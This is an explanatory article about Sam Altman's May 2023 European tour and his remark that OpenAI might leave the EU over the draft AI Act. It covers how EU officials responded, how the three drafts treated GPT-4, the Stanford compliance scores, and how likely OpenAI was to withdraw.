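# Sam Altman's May 2023 European Tour and His Threat to Leave the EU

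## What was Altman doing in Europe in May 2023, and what law was the EU writing?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, toured European capitals. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. In London on 24 May, Altman told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the law and would stop operating in the EU if it could not. EU officials objected, and the commissioner Thierry Breton spoke of blackmail. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

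### The tour

Altman announced the trip on Twitter at the end of March. He planned to visit 16 cities on five continents in May and June to meet users, developers and policymakers, according to *ChatGPT maker, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to visit India to meet users* (D'Cruze, 2023). Anyone able to gather at least 500 people could offer to host a meeting. The trip grew to 25 cities in 22 countries over four weeks, according to OpenAI's late-June account, *Insights from global conversations* (2023), which describes its purpose as listening to what people wanted from AI.

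OpenAI was also looking for a European office, and Altman told Bloomberg in Warsaw that the search was "part of the goal of this trip". He wanted a research and engineering office, "not a regulatory one", according to Polskie Radio's *OpenAI eyes Poland for new office location, praises local IT talent* (2023). He said this the day before he talked in London about leaving the EU.

In the first week, Altman visited Toronto, Washington, Rio de Janeiro and Lagos, in that order, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman visits Lagos in global AI push*. In Lagos he met entrepreneurs, students and government representatives. OpenAI did not invite the press, as at other stops.

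Altman went to Europe next, starting in Lisbon. Fox Business' *Big names in AI to convene at secretive Bilderberg meeting* reported beforehand that he was on the list for the Bilderberg Meeting, a private annual gathering of politicians and business leaders held there from 18 to 21 May. On Monday 22 May he met the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the economy minister, Nadia Calviño, in Madrid. According to the government's record of that meeting, La Moncloa's *The President of the Government of Spain advocates guaranteeing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sánchez argued for a global body to supervise AI and called the AI Act a priority for Spain's coming presidency of the Council, the EU body made up of member-state governments. Spain was to take over that presidency on 1 July and would then chair the member states' side of the negotiation.

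On Tuesday 23 May, Altman spoke at the University of Warsaw, according to the host, IDEAS NCBR (2023), and met the Polish prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki. The prime minister's office, quoted by Polskie Radio, said the subjects included opportunities for Polish companies and "issues related to legal regulations". The same day, Altman met President Emmanuel Macron in Paris. Macron's office had said they would discuss France's place in the AI race and regulation "at the European and international level", according to The Star's *France's Macron to host meeting with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman in Paris* (2023).

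In London on Wednesday 24 May, Altman and the heads of two rival AI developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and that the companies agreed to work with a new British taskforce on AI models. Altman also spoke at University College London, where people queued to get into the 985-seat auditorium, according to Kahn (2023), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*. A handful of protesters stood outside, and he came out to talk to them.

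Altman spoke at the Technical University of Munich, almost certainly on Thursday 25 May. The university's invitation gives that date and a time of 2:30 p.m. (TUM, 2023), and its report of the event, also dated 25 May, says he visited "today" (TUM, 2023). DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) instead puts the appearance on Wednesday 24 May. He met the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, in Berlin before the event, according to The Vibes' *OpenAI boss urges EU to be ‘proactive’ with AI regulation* (2023), which does not give the day of the meeting. *OpenAI chief seeks to calm fears on job losses* (Boyle and Benhamou, 2023) reports that by Friday 26 May he was back in Paris, where he told an audience that AI would not wipe out whole sectors of work.

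The tour skipped Brussels, which had been on the March list. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was travelling across Europe that week and did meet Breton, along with the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading its work on the law, according to Courthouse News.

### What Altman was asking governments for

Altman had spent much of that month asking for regulation. On 16 May, between tour stops in Toronto and Rio, he testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rules for AI, alongside an IBM executive and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Asked what he would do first, he proposed a new federal agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The agency could also revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards.

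It is hard to tell how strict this would have been. The Washington Times (2023) quotes Altman proposing "licensing and testing requirements" for powerful models, while SiliconANGLE (2023) reports "licensing or registration requirements", and registering a model is a much lighter duty than getting permission to build it. He also wanted developers and outsiders to test models before release, and the results to be published. He preferred to set the threshold by what a model can do, while others would set it by the computing power used to train it. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which capabilities he meant, he was reluctant at first, then gave the examples of a model that could manipulate people's beliefs and one that could help create new biological agents.

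On 22 May, the day of the Madrid meeting, Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than any that existed then, and they thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. They also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the largest projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Altman repeated the comparison in Munich, where he called an international framework "a very good idea", according to TUM.

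In the same post, Altman and his two co-authors said companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. They judged the risks of existing systems to be comparable to those of other internet technologies. Altman therefore didn't contradict himself by asking for a licensing agency in Washington and complaining about the AI Act in London, because he wanted strict control of future systems and the EU was about to regulate the product he was already selling. This position was convenient for OpenAI, but he had stated it openly before the London remark.

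He also did not reject the European law outright. The Vibes reported that he said in Munich there was "a version of the European AI Act that can be good". In London, he said he preferred something between the traditional European and American approaches.

### OpenAI's first clash with a European regulator

By then OpenAI had already faced action under the EU's existing privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model, and it objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age question and a form that let Europeans object to the use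 of their data for training.

ThePrint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* calls this OpenAI's first clash with regulators. The clash had nothing to do with the AI Act, which was still a draft with no legal force.

### How the EU makes a law

An EU law of this kind starts as a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council each prepare their own amended version. Negotiators from all three then agree on a single text in closed-door meetings called trilogues, and the law passes only if Parliament and Council both approve that text. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national laws to carry it out.

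In the Council, governments normally decide by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four states can block a text if they hold more than 35 per cent of the population. Spain, Poland, France and Germany, the four EU countries whose leaders Altman met that week, hold a little over half. Nothing in the records of those meetings shows that he asked for a blocking vote, and these are obvious countries for any technology executive to visit. But he did not go to Brussels, so his tour covered only the national governments' side of the negotiation.

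### Three drafts and one model

There were three drafts of the AI Act when Altman was in Europe, and they treated a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, quite differently.

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. It sorts AI by use, banning a few uses outright, leaving most alone, and allowing others only under strict duties. Systems for this third group of uses are called high-risk, and they are the most debated category. They include systems that screen job applicants, mark exams, decide who gets credit, and run critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure.

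This works well enough for software with one purpose, but GPT-4 has no single purpose, and the 2021 text did not address such models. If a company had used GPT-4 to build a tool for screening job applicants, that company would have been responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. OpenAI would have had to do little more than tell ChatGPT's users that they were talking to a machine.

The Council tried to close this gap in its position of 6 December 2022. It defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends for generally applicable functions, such as question answering, translation or image recognition, and that others can use in many contexts and build into many other systems. If such a system might be used in a high-risk application, its provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would later adapt through separate rules. A provider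 could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. ChatGPT had been released only six days before ministers agreed this text, so they are unlikely to have written it with ChatGPT in mind. OpenAI had already argued against this sort of treatment in a White Paper that it gave to EU officials in 2022.

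Parliament was slower, so it had to deal with ChatGPT. MEPs drew up their provisions on generative tools only weeks before the vote, according to ThePrint. On 11 May 2023, less than two weeks before Altman reached Madrid, the two lead committees adopted a draft that added a new category, the foundation model, defined as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A new Article 28b set out duties for foundation models that applied however the model was used.

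| Draft | How it treated a model like GPT-4 | What OpenAI would have owed |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Not addressed as such; duties depended on the use of the finished system | For ChatGPT, a notice that the user is talking to a machine |
| Council, December 2022 | A general-purpose AI system that might end up in high-risk uses | High-risk requirements in adapted form, unless OpenAI excluded all high-risk uses in good faith |
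| Parliament's committees, May 2023 | A foundation model, in a category of its own | The duties in Article 28b, whatever the use |

Under Article 28b, the provider of a foundation model would have to do the following before putting it on the EU market:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts, and document the risks that remain;
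- use only datasets under proper data governance, which includes checking the sources for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them throughout the model's life;
- reduce energy use and waste, and make it possible to measure the model's consumption;
- write technical documentation and instructions clear enough for companies building on the model to meet their own duties, and keep the documentation for ten years;
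- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) also had to tell users that they were dealing with an AI system, build in adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

The copyright duty got the most press coverage, some of it inaccurate. ThePrint describes it as a duty to disclose "any copyrighted material" used in training, which would mean something close to a full list. The committees asked for a "sufficiently detailed" summary and did not define how detailed that was. Some MEPs had first wanted to ban training on copyrighted material altogether, but gave that up in exchange for stronger transparency rules.

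Article 28b lists many duties, but they are lighter than the full set for high-risk systems, and MEPs added a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) saying they were not classing foundation models as high-risk. This makes Altman's complaint in London a little puzzling. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, reported that his doubts centred on the high-risk category, which might include ChatGPT and GPT-4 under the wording of the time. That is a fair description of the Council's draft, but it fits the newer draft from Parliament's committees much less well. In that draft, a foundation model had its own duties and became part of a high-risk system only when someone put it to a high-risk use.

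None of the three texts was final. The full Parliament did not vote until 14 June, and the trilogue could start only after that. DW reported at the time that the law would probably not take effect until 2025.

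## What did Altman say in London, and how did EU officials respond?

Altman discussed regulation twice at University College London on 24 May 2023, first in an on-stage interview before a full auditorium and then with reporters. He told the reporters that OpenAI might leave the EU. Some reports merged the two conversations. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations* reports that he said it to "attendees", and Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Ramping Up His EU Charm Offensive* places the remark at "a tech conference". But Perrigo, who covered the event for TIME and published the remark first, places it on the sidelines of the talk, and both AFP (2023) and Quartz report that Altman was speaking to reporters.

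### The talk and the protest

On stage, Altman spoke mildly about Europe. According to Courthouse News, he said the "right answer" was probably somewhere between the traditional European and British approach and that of the United States. He warned against overregulating "before you know what shape the technology is going to be", but still thought enforceable global norms were possible. Kahn adds that he defended open-source AI and wanted the world to treat the very largest systems at least as seriously as nuclear material, the position he and his co-founders had published two days earlier. He doesn't mention leaving Europe in either account of the talk.

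Altman spent much of the talk on other subjects. He worried about disinformation that AI tailors to one person's biases, but thought social media platforms mattered more than language models, because false text has little effect until someone spreads it. He also expected AI to reduce inequality across the world.

The half-dozen protesters outside wanted something far stricter than the AI Act. Alistair Stewart, a graduate student who helped organise the protest, told Kahn that the group wanted developers to stop building systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment", that is, found a way to keep a future superintelligent system from harming humanity. Gideon Futerman, another protester, told Perrigo that Altman came out to meet them, said he understood their concerns but did not think anyone could stop the technology, and denied that OpenAI was in a race.

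### The London remark in three versions

In Perrigo's report, the fullest account of the remarks, Altman said OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act's wording, mainly about the high-risk category. "Either we'll be able to solve those requirements or not," he said. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He added that OpenAI would try, but "there are technical limits to what's possible". He also said the law was "not inherently flawed", although "the subtle details here really matter".

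The Financial Times quoted Altman more briefly: "We will try to comply, but if we can't comply we will cease operating." It also quoted him as having "many concerns" about the law, according to a news report excerpted on downes.ca. DW words these quotations slightly differently, probably because it translated them back from German. The condition is the same as in TIME, but the sentence that other outlets took from the Financial Times sounds blunter because it omits the technical limits and his concession that the law was not inherently flawed.

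Reuters' *OpenAI may leave the EU if regulations bite* (2023) paraphrases Altman, rather than quoting him, as saying that OpenAI "might consider" leaving if it could not comply, but would try to comply first. It does quote his harshest criticism of the law. The current draft "would be over-regulating", he told the agency, "but we have heard it's going to get pulled back". He suggested "changing the definition of general purpose AI systems" as a remedy.

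That request and his complaint about the high-risk category both fit the Council's draft better than the Parliament committees' draft, because a narrower definition in the Council's draft could have exempted OpenAI from the high-risk requirements. In these reports, he did not say which draft he meant.

Altman also did not say who had told him that the draft would be "pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) took the phrase to mean that the EU would withdraw the draft altogether. He more likely expected a softer text, since his next sentence was "They are still talking about it."

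Other outlets changed the condition as they repeated the remark. Altman had said OpenAI would leave if it was unable to comply. By the next day, Reuters reported, in a story carried by ThePrint, that he had "threatened" to leave if the EU "overregulated", and AFP reported that OpenAI might leave if the EU "pushed ahead" with the law. AFP's wording implied that passing the AI Act would be enough for OpenAI to leave, which Altman had not said.

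The remark may not have been a threat. The Decoder thought Altman was "just stating the obvious", and taken literally that is right, because a company that cannot meet a binding law cannot lawfully sell its product under it. Kahn, who was among the reporters around Altman after the talk, left the remark out of his article. Perhaps it didn't sound like an ultimatum in the room, or he didn't hear it.

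But Altman said it while legislators could still change the text, and on the same day he told Reuters what changes he wanted. In the published quotations, he did not name any requirement that OpenAI would find technically impossible, so officials had nothing specific to fix. It was reasonable for them to take his remark as pressure, whatever he intended.

### Breton's reply and the AI Pact

Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the EU's internal market and the AI Act, replied on Thursday 25 May in a tweet linking to the Financial Times article. "There is no point in attempting blackmail," he wrote. He described the blackmail as the claim that Europe was holding up generative AI by writing a clear framework for it, and added that the EU wanted to "assist companies in their preparation" for the law. He told Reuters, in remarks reprinted by DW, that the rules were there for the security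 and well-being of citizens and that "this cannot be bargained".

Altman doesn't claim in any of the quotations above that Europe was delaying the technology, which is the claim Breton attacked. He had complained that OpenAI might not be able to meet the requirements. The text was open to bargaining in the ordinary sense, since Parliament and Council were about to spend months negotiating it. Breton presumably meant that a company could not bargain over it by talking about leaving.

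Breton pointed to a voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, as proof that he was helping companies. The AI Act might take up to three years to apply in full because it would give companies a long grace period, and Breton wanted all the main AI developers, European or not, to follow its broad outlines before then. He suggested to a committee of MEPs that the pact might include labelling AI systems (Liboreiro, 2023, *'We can't afford to wait'*).

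The timing shows that the pact was not a response to Altman, although Liboreiro presents the two together. Breton agreed on the pact at his meeting with Google's Pichai in Brussels on 24 May. Reuters first published the news just before 4 p.m. Brussels time, according to the timestamp on Foo (2023), *EU, Google to develop voluntary AI pact ahead of new AI rules*. TIME published Altman's London remark about four hours later. Breton's line that "it's not pick-and-choose" in Europe, meaning that companies have to respect all of its rules, also comes from his statement after meeting Pichai.

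Brad Smith, president of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, took a calmer tone. At an event in the United States on 25 May, he said he was optimistic that "reason will prevail" and that the final law would be an acceptable compromise.

### The members of Parliament

Three MEPs who had worked on the law spoke to Reuters the same Thursday, and ThePrint carried their replies.

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian MEP who was leading Parliament's drafting, disputed the idea that the text would get softer: "I don't see any dilution happening anytime soon." He invited Altman to Parliament to explain his concerns and hear what MEPs thought. He also said the new provisions on generative tools were mainly about transparency, and that he saw no reason for any company to shy away from that. His description was incomplete, because the committees' draft also had duties on risk, data governance and security.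 It also didn't address Altman's stated complaint, which was about the high-risk category, and the two men were to some extent talking about different drafts.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP, also spoke of blackmail, and said MEPs should not give in to it from American companies. She added that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data governance, transparency, safety and security, its systems "aren't fit for the European market". Her argument was stronger than Breton's because she accepted that OpenAI should leave if it could not comply, and Parliament therefore had no reason to change the law to keep it. This holds as long as a competent company can meet the requirements. Altman had suggested that technical limits might make some of them impossible to meet, but neither he nor van Sparrentak specified which.

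Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP, said Altman might be trying to push his agenda among individual countries, but that the plans in Brussels were "in full swing". He expected some amendments and did not rule out the kind Altman wanted, but he doubted that they would change the law's overall direction.

### The cancelled visit to Brussels

Reuters reported on 25 May, citing two sources familiar with the matter, that Altman had cancelled a visit to Brussels. He could have used the visit to make his case to EU officials directly that week. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The Associated Press story in Courthouse News also noted that Brussels was missing from the list of European stops Altman had tweeted.

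Reuters reported on 25 May that Altman's planned visit to Brussels had been cancelled, although two statements from the day before seem to suggest that he went. Kahn wrote that Altman "will be meeting with European Union officials in Brussels", but this was a plan. Altman said in London that he had met EU regulators on the tour to discuss the law. Perrigo does not say who they were or where they met, so the meetings may well have taken place in another city. Any later account that places Altman in Brussels that week conflicts with Reuters, and may be based on the original plan or on confusion with his 1 June meeting with the Commission's president.

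Reuters gave no reason for the cancellation and did not say when it happened. Altman may have dropped the visit before he spoke in London, so the row may not have been the reason.

### "No plans to leave"

On Friday 26 May, two days after the remark, Altman tweeted about a "very productive week" of talks in Europe on regulating AI. He wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating there and "of course" had "no plans to leave".

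Most outlets called this a reversal. Mukherjee and Coulter, in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*, wrote that he was "reversing a threat". Dropping the talk of leaving mattered politically, but he gave up very little of his actual position. He had never said that OpenAI planned to leave, only that it would if it could not comply, and a company can have no plans to leave and still expect to go in that case. He also did not take back his view that the draft would over-regulate.

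His remarks in Paris support this reading. That Friday he spoke publicly at Station F, a start-up campus, with its director, Roxanne Varza. Gizmodo reports that he told a crowd in Paris that week he had not been serious about leaving, but the words it quotes are more guarded: "We plan to comply. We want to offer services in Europe." He added, "We just want to make sure we're technically able to." This is the same condition he set in London, put more politely. *A conversation with OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman*, an attendee's published record of the Station F event, says headlines made Altman look less consistent than he was.

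The MEPs replied to the tweet through Reuters. Lagodinsky was glad that they would not have to speak "the language of threats and ultimatums", and he called Parliament "an ally for AI, not an enemy". Van Sparrentak hoped that she and her colleagues would keep standing firm and hold companies to clear obligations on transparency, security and environmental standards. "Voluntary codes of conduct are not the European way," she said. She was responding to Altman, but the EU's own commissioner had launched a voluntary pact two days earlier.

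### An office in Europe

"We really need an office in Europe," Altman told Politico at the end of that week. "We also just really want one." Gizmodo treated this as part of a charm offensive after his threat to leave. He had already been looking for an office before the London remark, but his emphasis had changed since Warsaw, where he had ruled out a regulatory office. The draft law would have required OpenAI to have a presence in the EU, and according to Gizmodo, the country it chose would have had direct oversight of the company. According to TNW's *OpenAI CEO teases European HQ ahead of fresh talks with EU* (2023), Altman said he would pick France if he went by AI research talent alone.

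In the same interview, he also objected to the law's copyright provision. He said that asking for disclosure sounded like "a great thing", but that people had copied data across so many websites that it would be hard for him to "legally warrant every piece of copyrighted content" in a dataset. Parliament's committees had asked only for a summary, a much lighter duty than guaranteeing every item.

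OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States that summer in London, which is not in the EU. By mid-September it had announced a second office, in Dublin. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Reuters that Dublin would not be the European headquarters, according to Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023).

### Meetings with the Commission in June

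OpenAI was in touch with the Commission again within days. On 31 May it met members of the cabinet, or private office, of Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of competition and digital policy. The meeting is known from a records request, *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI* (Henning, 2023). One of the released files is OpenAI's request to see Vestager herself. Its reference number is much lower than the one on the minutes, so if the Commission numbers its documents in order, OpenAI had probably asked for the meeting weeks before the row.

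On Thursday 1 June Altman met Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission. Meijer reports in *EU's von der Leyen to meet OpenAI CEO Altman on Thursday* that a spokesperson had announced the meeting two days earlier without further detail. TNW reported beforehand that it would take place in Brussels. Von der Leyen afterwards tweeted a photograph and a polite message that committed neither side to anything. She wrote that AI could improve people's lives, "but we must mitigate risks and build trust", as quoted by Goyal (2023) in *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'*. The newsletter What Did OpenAI Do This Week also quotes her as saying that AI firms "need to play their part".

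EU officials told Reuters on 30 May that Breton would meet Altman in San Francisco for a "working session" on how OpenAI would implement the AI Act, with "an in-depth discussion on datasets", according to Inquirer's *EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June* (2023). Breton also wanted OpenAI to join the AI Pact.

Five days before the meeting, Breton published *Artificial intelligence* (Breton, 2023), which distinguished AI for uses such as reading medical images from applications that generate text, voices or pictures. The first group would need certification before anyone could use it. The second, "like ChatGPT or MidJourney", would have to meet transparency obligations. So the commissioner behind the law did not regard ChatGPT as a high-risk system, at least in this short public summary. This could have reassured Altman more than anything Breton had said in May, although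 it didn't settle how the law would treat the model underneath ChatGPT.

Altman and Breton met on Friday 23 June. Altman said he agreed with the EU's approach to AI and praised "the foresight on taking this issue so seriously", according to Gulf News' *Zuckerberg, Altman offer support for EU regulation of AI*. He told Breton that OpenAI looked forward to "offering a European service in compliance with the European market" and to having it running well in advance.

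The draft had not softened in the meantime, and the position that the full Parliament adopted on 14 June still included the duties for foundation models. Altman had already called the law "not inherently flawed" in London, and he could now praise the EU's general approach without accepting every article. He was not the only agreeable executive. Breton said the same day that he and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, were "aligned" on AI regulation, and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, expressed support for the aims of the AI Pact.

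The Commission formally launched the pact in November 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission calls on industry to commit to the AI Pact*. About 100 companies signed it after the AI Act came into force in August 2024, though Meta decided not to. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories.

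## Could OpenAI have complied with the draft law, and could it have left?

Altman said OpenAI would leave the EU only if it could not comply with the AI Act. In mid-2023 OpenAI fell short of Parliament's draft mostly because it did not publish information it already had, although a few duties would have been hard for any developer to meet. Leaving would have been very expensive, and OpenAI has since expanded in the EU.

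### Would GPT-4 have been high-risk?

Altman's worry that GPT-4 might be classed as high-risk was reasonable under the Council's draft, since people can use GPT-4 to sort job applications or mark exams. It was mostly mistaken under Parliament's draft, in which the high-risk requirements applied only if a particular system qualified, according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). Parliament's draft was still new when Altman spoke, so he may have been working from the older text. But negotiators still had to merge the two drafts, so his complaint was still relevant.

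Even the Council's draft was less strict than Altman made it sound. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have given the Commission up to 18 months after the law entered into force to adapt the requirements to general-purpose systems, and required it to take technical feasibility into account. A requirement that no developer could meet would have gone against that instruction. OpenAI would also have checked its own compliance, with no need for an outside body to approve the model.

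The Council's exemption for providers that excluded all high-risk uses would probably not have applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI's usage policies that spring banned automated decisions about who gets credit, a job or a place at a school. But with so many users, OpenAI could hardly have claimed in good faith that nobody would ask ChatGPT to rank CVs.

### The Stanford study

Three weeks after the London remark, Stanford researchers published a test of how far AI developers already met Parliament's draft. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) found 22 requirements for foundation models in the draft and assessed the 12 they could check from public information. These covered data (three requirements), computing power and energy (two), the model itself (four) and its deployment (three). They scored the flagship models of ten developers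 from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors scored every model separately, agreed fairly closely, and resolved their differences with their co-authors.

No model came near full marks. Tech Brew (2023) reports the totals for the first four models below, and DailyAI's *Stanford study tests foundational AI model compliance against the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the two lowest.

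| Model | Developer | Score out of 48 | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Hugging Face/BigScience | 36 | 75% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 27 | 56% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 25 | 52% |
| LLaMA | Meta | 21 | 44% |
| Claude | Anthropic | 7 | 15% |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | 5 | 10% |

Aleph Alpha, a German company, evidently gained no advantage from being European. Most developers did badly in the same four areas: copyrighted data, energy use, reducing risks, and evaluation.

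These scores measure what a company publishes much more than how safe its model is. Under the study's scoring guide, *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers' Compliance*, a developer earned four points for computing power by stating the model's size, the training time and hardware, the amount of computation, and some context such as who supplied the computers. OpenAI knew all of this about GPT-4, but its technical report withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. According to DailyAI, GPT-4 got one point out of four on data sources, the score the guide gives for a description as vague as "Internet data".

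Some of the missing points would have taken almost no work to earn. One requirement was to disclose the EU member states where the model was on the market. GPT-4 and Claude scored highest on this, with two points each, according to Greenberg in *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?*. A company can list those countries in an afternoon, and these developers had presumably not done so because no law yet required it.

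### What OpenAI couldn't do and what it preferred not to do

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that developers could feasibly meet the 12 requirements, and that many could score in the high 30s or 40s with plausible changes. They added up the better of the GPT-4 and BLOOM scores on each requirement, for a total of 42. GPT-4 scored a combined 17 points lower than BLOOM on the requirements where BLOOM did better, and 6 points higher on those where GPT-4 did better.

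This does not quite prove that one company could score 42, because the two developers had released their models in opposite ways. Anyone could download BLOOM, and developers of open models scored well on disclosure but had little control over how people used them. OpenAI kept GPT-4 on its own servers, which made control easier, but it did not disclose the details. OpenAI's problem was easier to fix, because it could describe its data and hardware without giving up control of the model, whereas an open developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

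For judging Altman's remark, the study's weakness is that it left out ten requirements. The study notes that these include some of the most substantive ones, so its scores underestimate the difficulty of complying with the whole text. If Altman had a real technical limit in mind, it was more likely to be among these ten. For example, Parliament's draft required "appropriate" levels of interpretability, meaning roughly that people can understand how a model reaches its output. In 2023 no developer could explain in any detail how a large language model arrived at a given answer. OpenAI's ability to comply would have depended on how much explanation regulators accepted as appropriate, which nobody knew yet.

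A few of the 12 assessed requirements were difficult too. Researchers disagreed about how to measure the energy used in training, and there were almost no accepted standards for testing models. The draft also required developers to explain why they could not reduce the remaining risks, which none of the ten developers had done. No developer could guarantee that a chatbot would never produce output that breaks EU law, but the draft required only adequate safeguards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2023).

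Complying with the copyright rule was partly a technical problem for OpenAI and partly a matter of preference. The Stanford researchers gave full marks only to a developer that separated copyrighted from other data in detail, which is more than the draft required. Altman had a point that OpenAI could not vouch for every item in its training data, but the company could certainly have summarized that data. It had commercial reasons not to, since a description could help competitors and give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit.

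OpenAI now publishes summaries of the content used to train its general-purpose models, as the final law requires, according to its customer help page, *EU AI Act*. This is good evidence that complying with the duty was always technically possible. OpenAI still discloses little beyond what it has to. In December 2025 it scored zero on whether it names the main public datasets behind its model, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry as a whole had also become less transparent since the year before.

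### What leaving would have cost

Nils Rauer, a technology partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, thought in May 2023 that OpenAI was unlikely to leave. "The EU is economically too important," he told Reuters, whose story ThePrint carried. He cited a single market of close to 500 million people and a 15-trillion-euro economy. His population figure is a little high (Bommasani and colleagues put it at 450 million), but the lower number doesn't weaken his argument.

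If OpenAI had left, its competitors would have stayed. Google had just agreed to work with Breton on the AI Pact, and a new French company, Mistral, was about to start building its own models. Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into the search engine and cloud services it offered across Europe, so it would have had to withdraw those products too or take on the legal duties itself.

Leaving the EU might not have let OpenAI avoid similar rules for long, either. Governments elsewhere were already borrowing ideas from the AI Act, and companies often apply EU rules worldwide because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two.

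The best evidence that OpenAI might really have left the EU is that it had blocked ChatGPT in Italy two months earlier, which showed it was willing to withdraw from a country at short notice. But it soon restored access, and it had much less reason to hurry over the AI Act, which was still years from taking effect.

A company can also hold back a single product. Google did this in May 2023, when it opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries but not in the EU. Bard launched there in July. Delaying a product was a much more realistic prospect for OpenAI than withdrawing from all 27 EU countries.

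### Google in Australia and Meta in Canada

Two disputes over payments for news show when a technology company carries out this kind of threat.

In January 2021 Australia was preparing a law to make Google and Facebook bargain with news publishers over payment, with an arbitrator to set the price if they couldn't agree. Google's managing director for Australia, Mel Silva, told a Senate committee that the company would have no real choice but to withdraw its search engine if the bill passed unchanged. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, replied that Australia did not respond to threats, and Microsoft offered Bing as a replacement. Google then signed deals with several large publishers. Parliament passed the law in February, and Google kept its search engine in Australia.

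The government also gave ground, amending the bill at the last minute so that the treasurer had to consider a platform's existing deals before applying the bargaining rules to it. Google had such deals, and the government did not apply the rules to it. Facebook probably deserves more credit for the amendments than Google, because it had actually blocked news in Australia for several days while negotiating them.

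Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had warned that it would remove news from Facebook and Instagram there, and it began doing so in August. Two years later it had still not restored the news. Google had also threatened to remove news links, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay publishers 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

Meta could carry out its threat with little loss because news was a small part of what people saw on its platforms, and it kept its Canadian users and advertisers. Google would have lost its main product in Australia, and it found a way to stay. OpenAI's position was much closer to Google's, since ChatGPT and the models behind it were nearly everything it sold. These are only two cases, and both laws were about paying publishers, which is always technically possible. Still, the cases support Rauer's judgement,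 and the Australian one shows that a company can win changes to a law without leaving.

### Was it a threat, a plain statement or an inconsistency?

The main evidence that Altman's comments were a bargaining threat is their timing. He made them while the draft law could still be changed, which Rauer found "no surprise". But if it was a threat, Altman handled it badly, because he didn't name a specific requirement for officials to fix and he dropped the talk of leaving within two days without getting anything in return.

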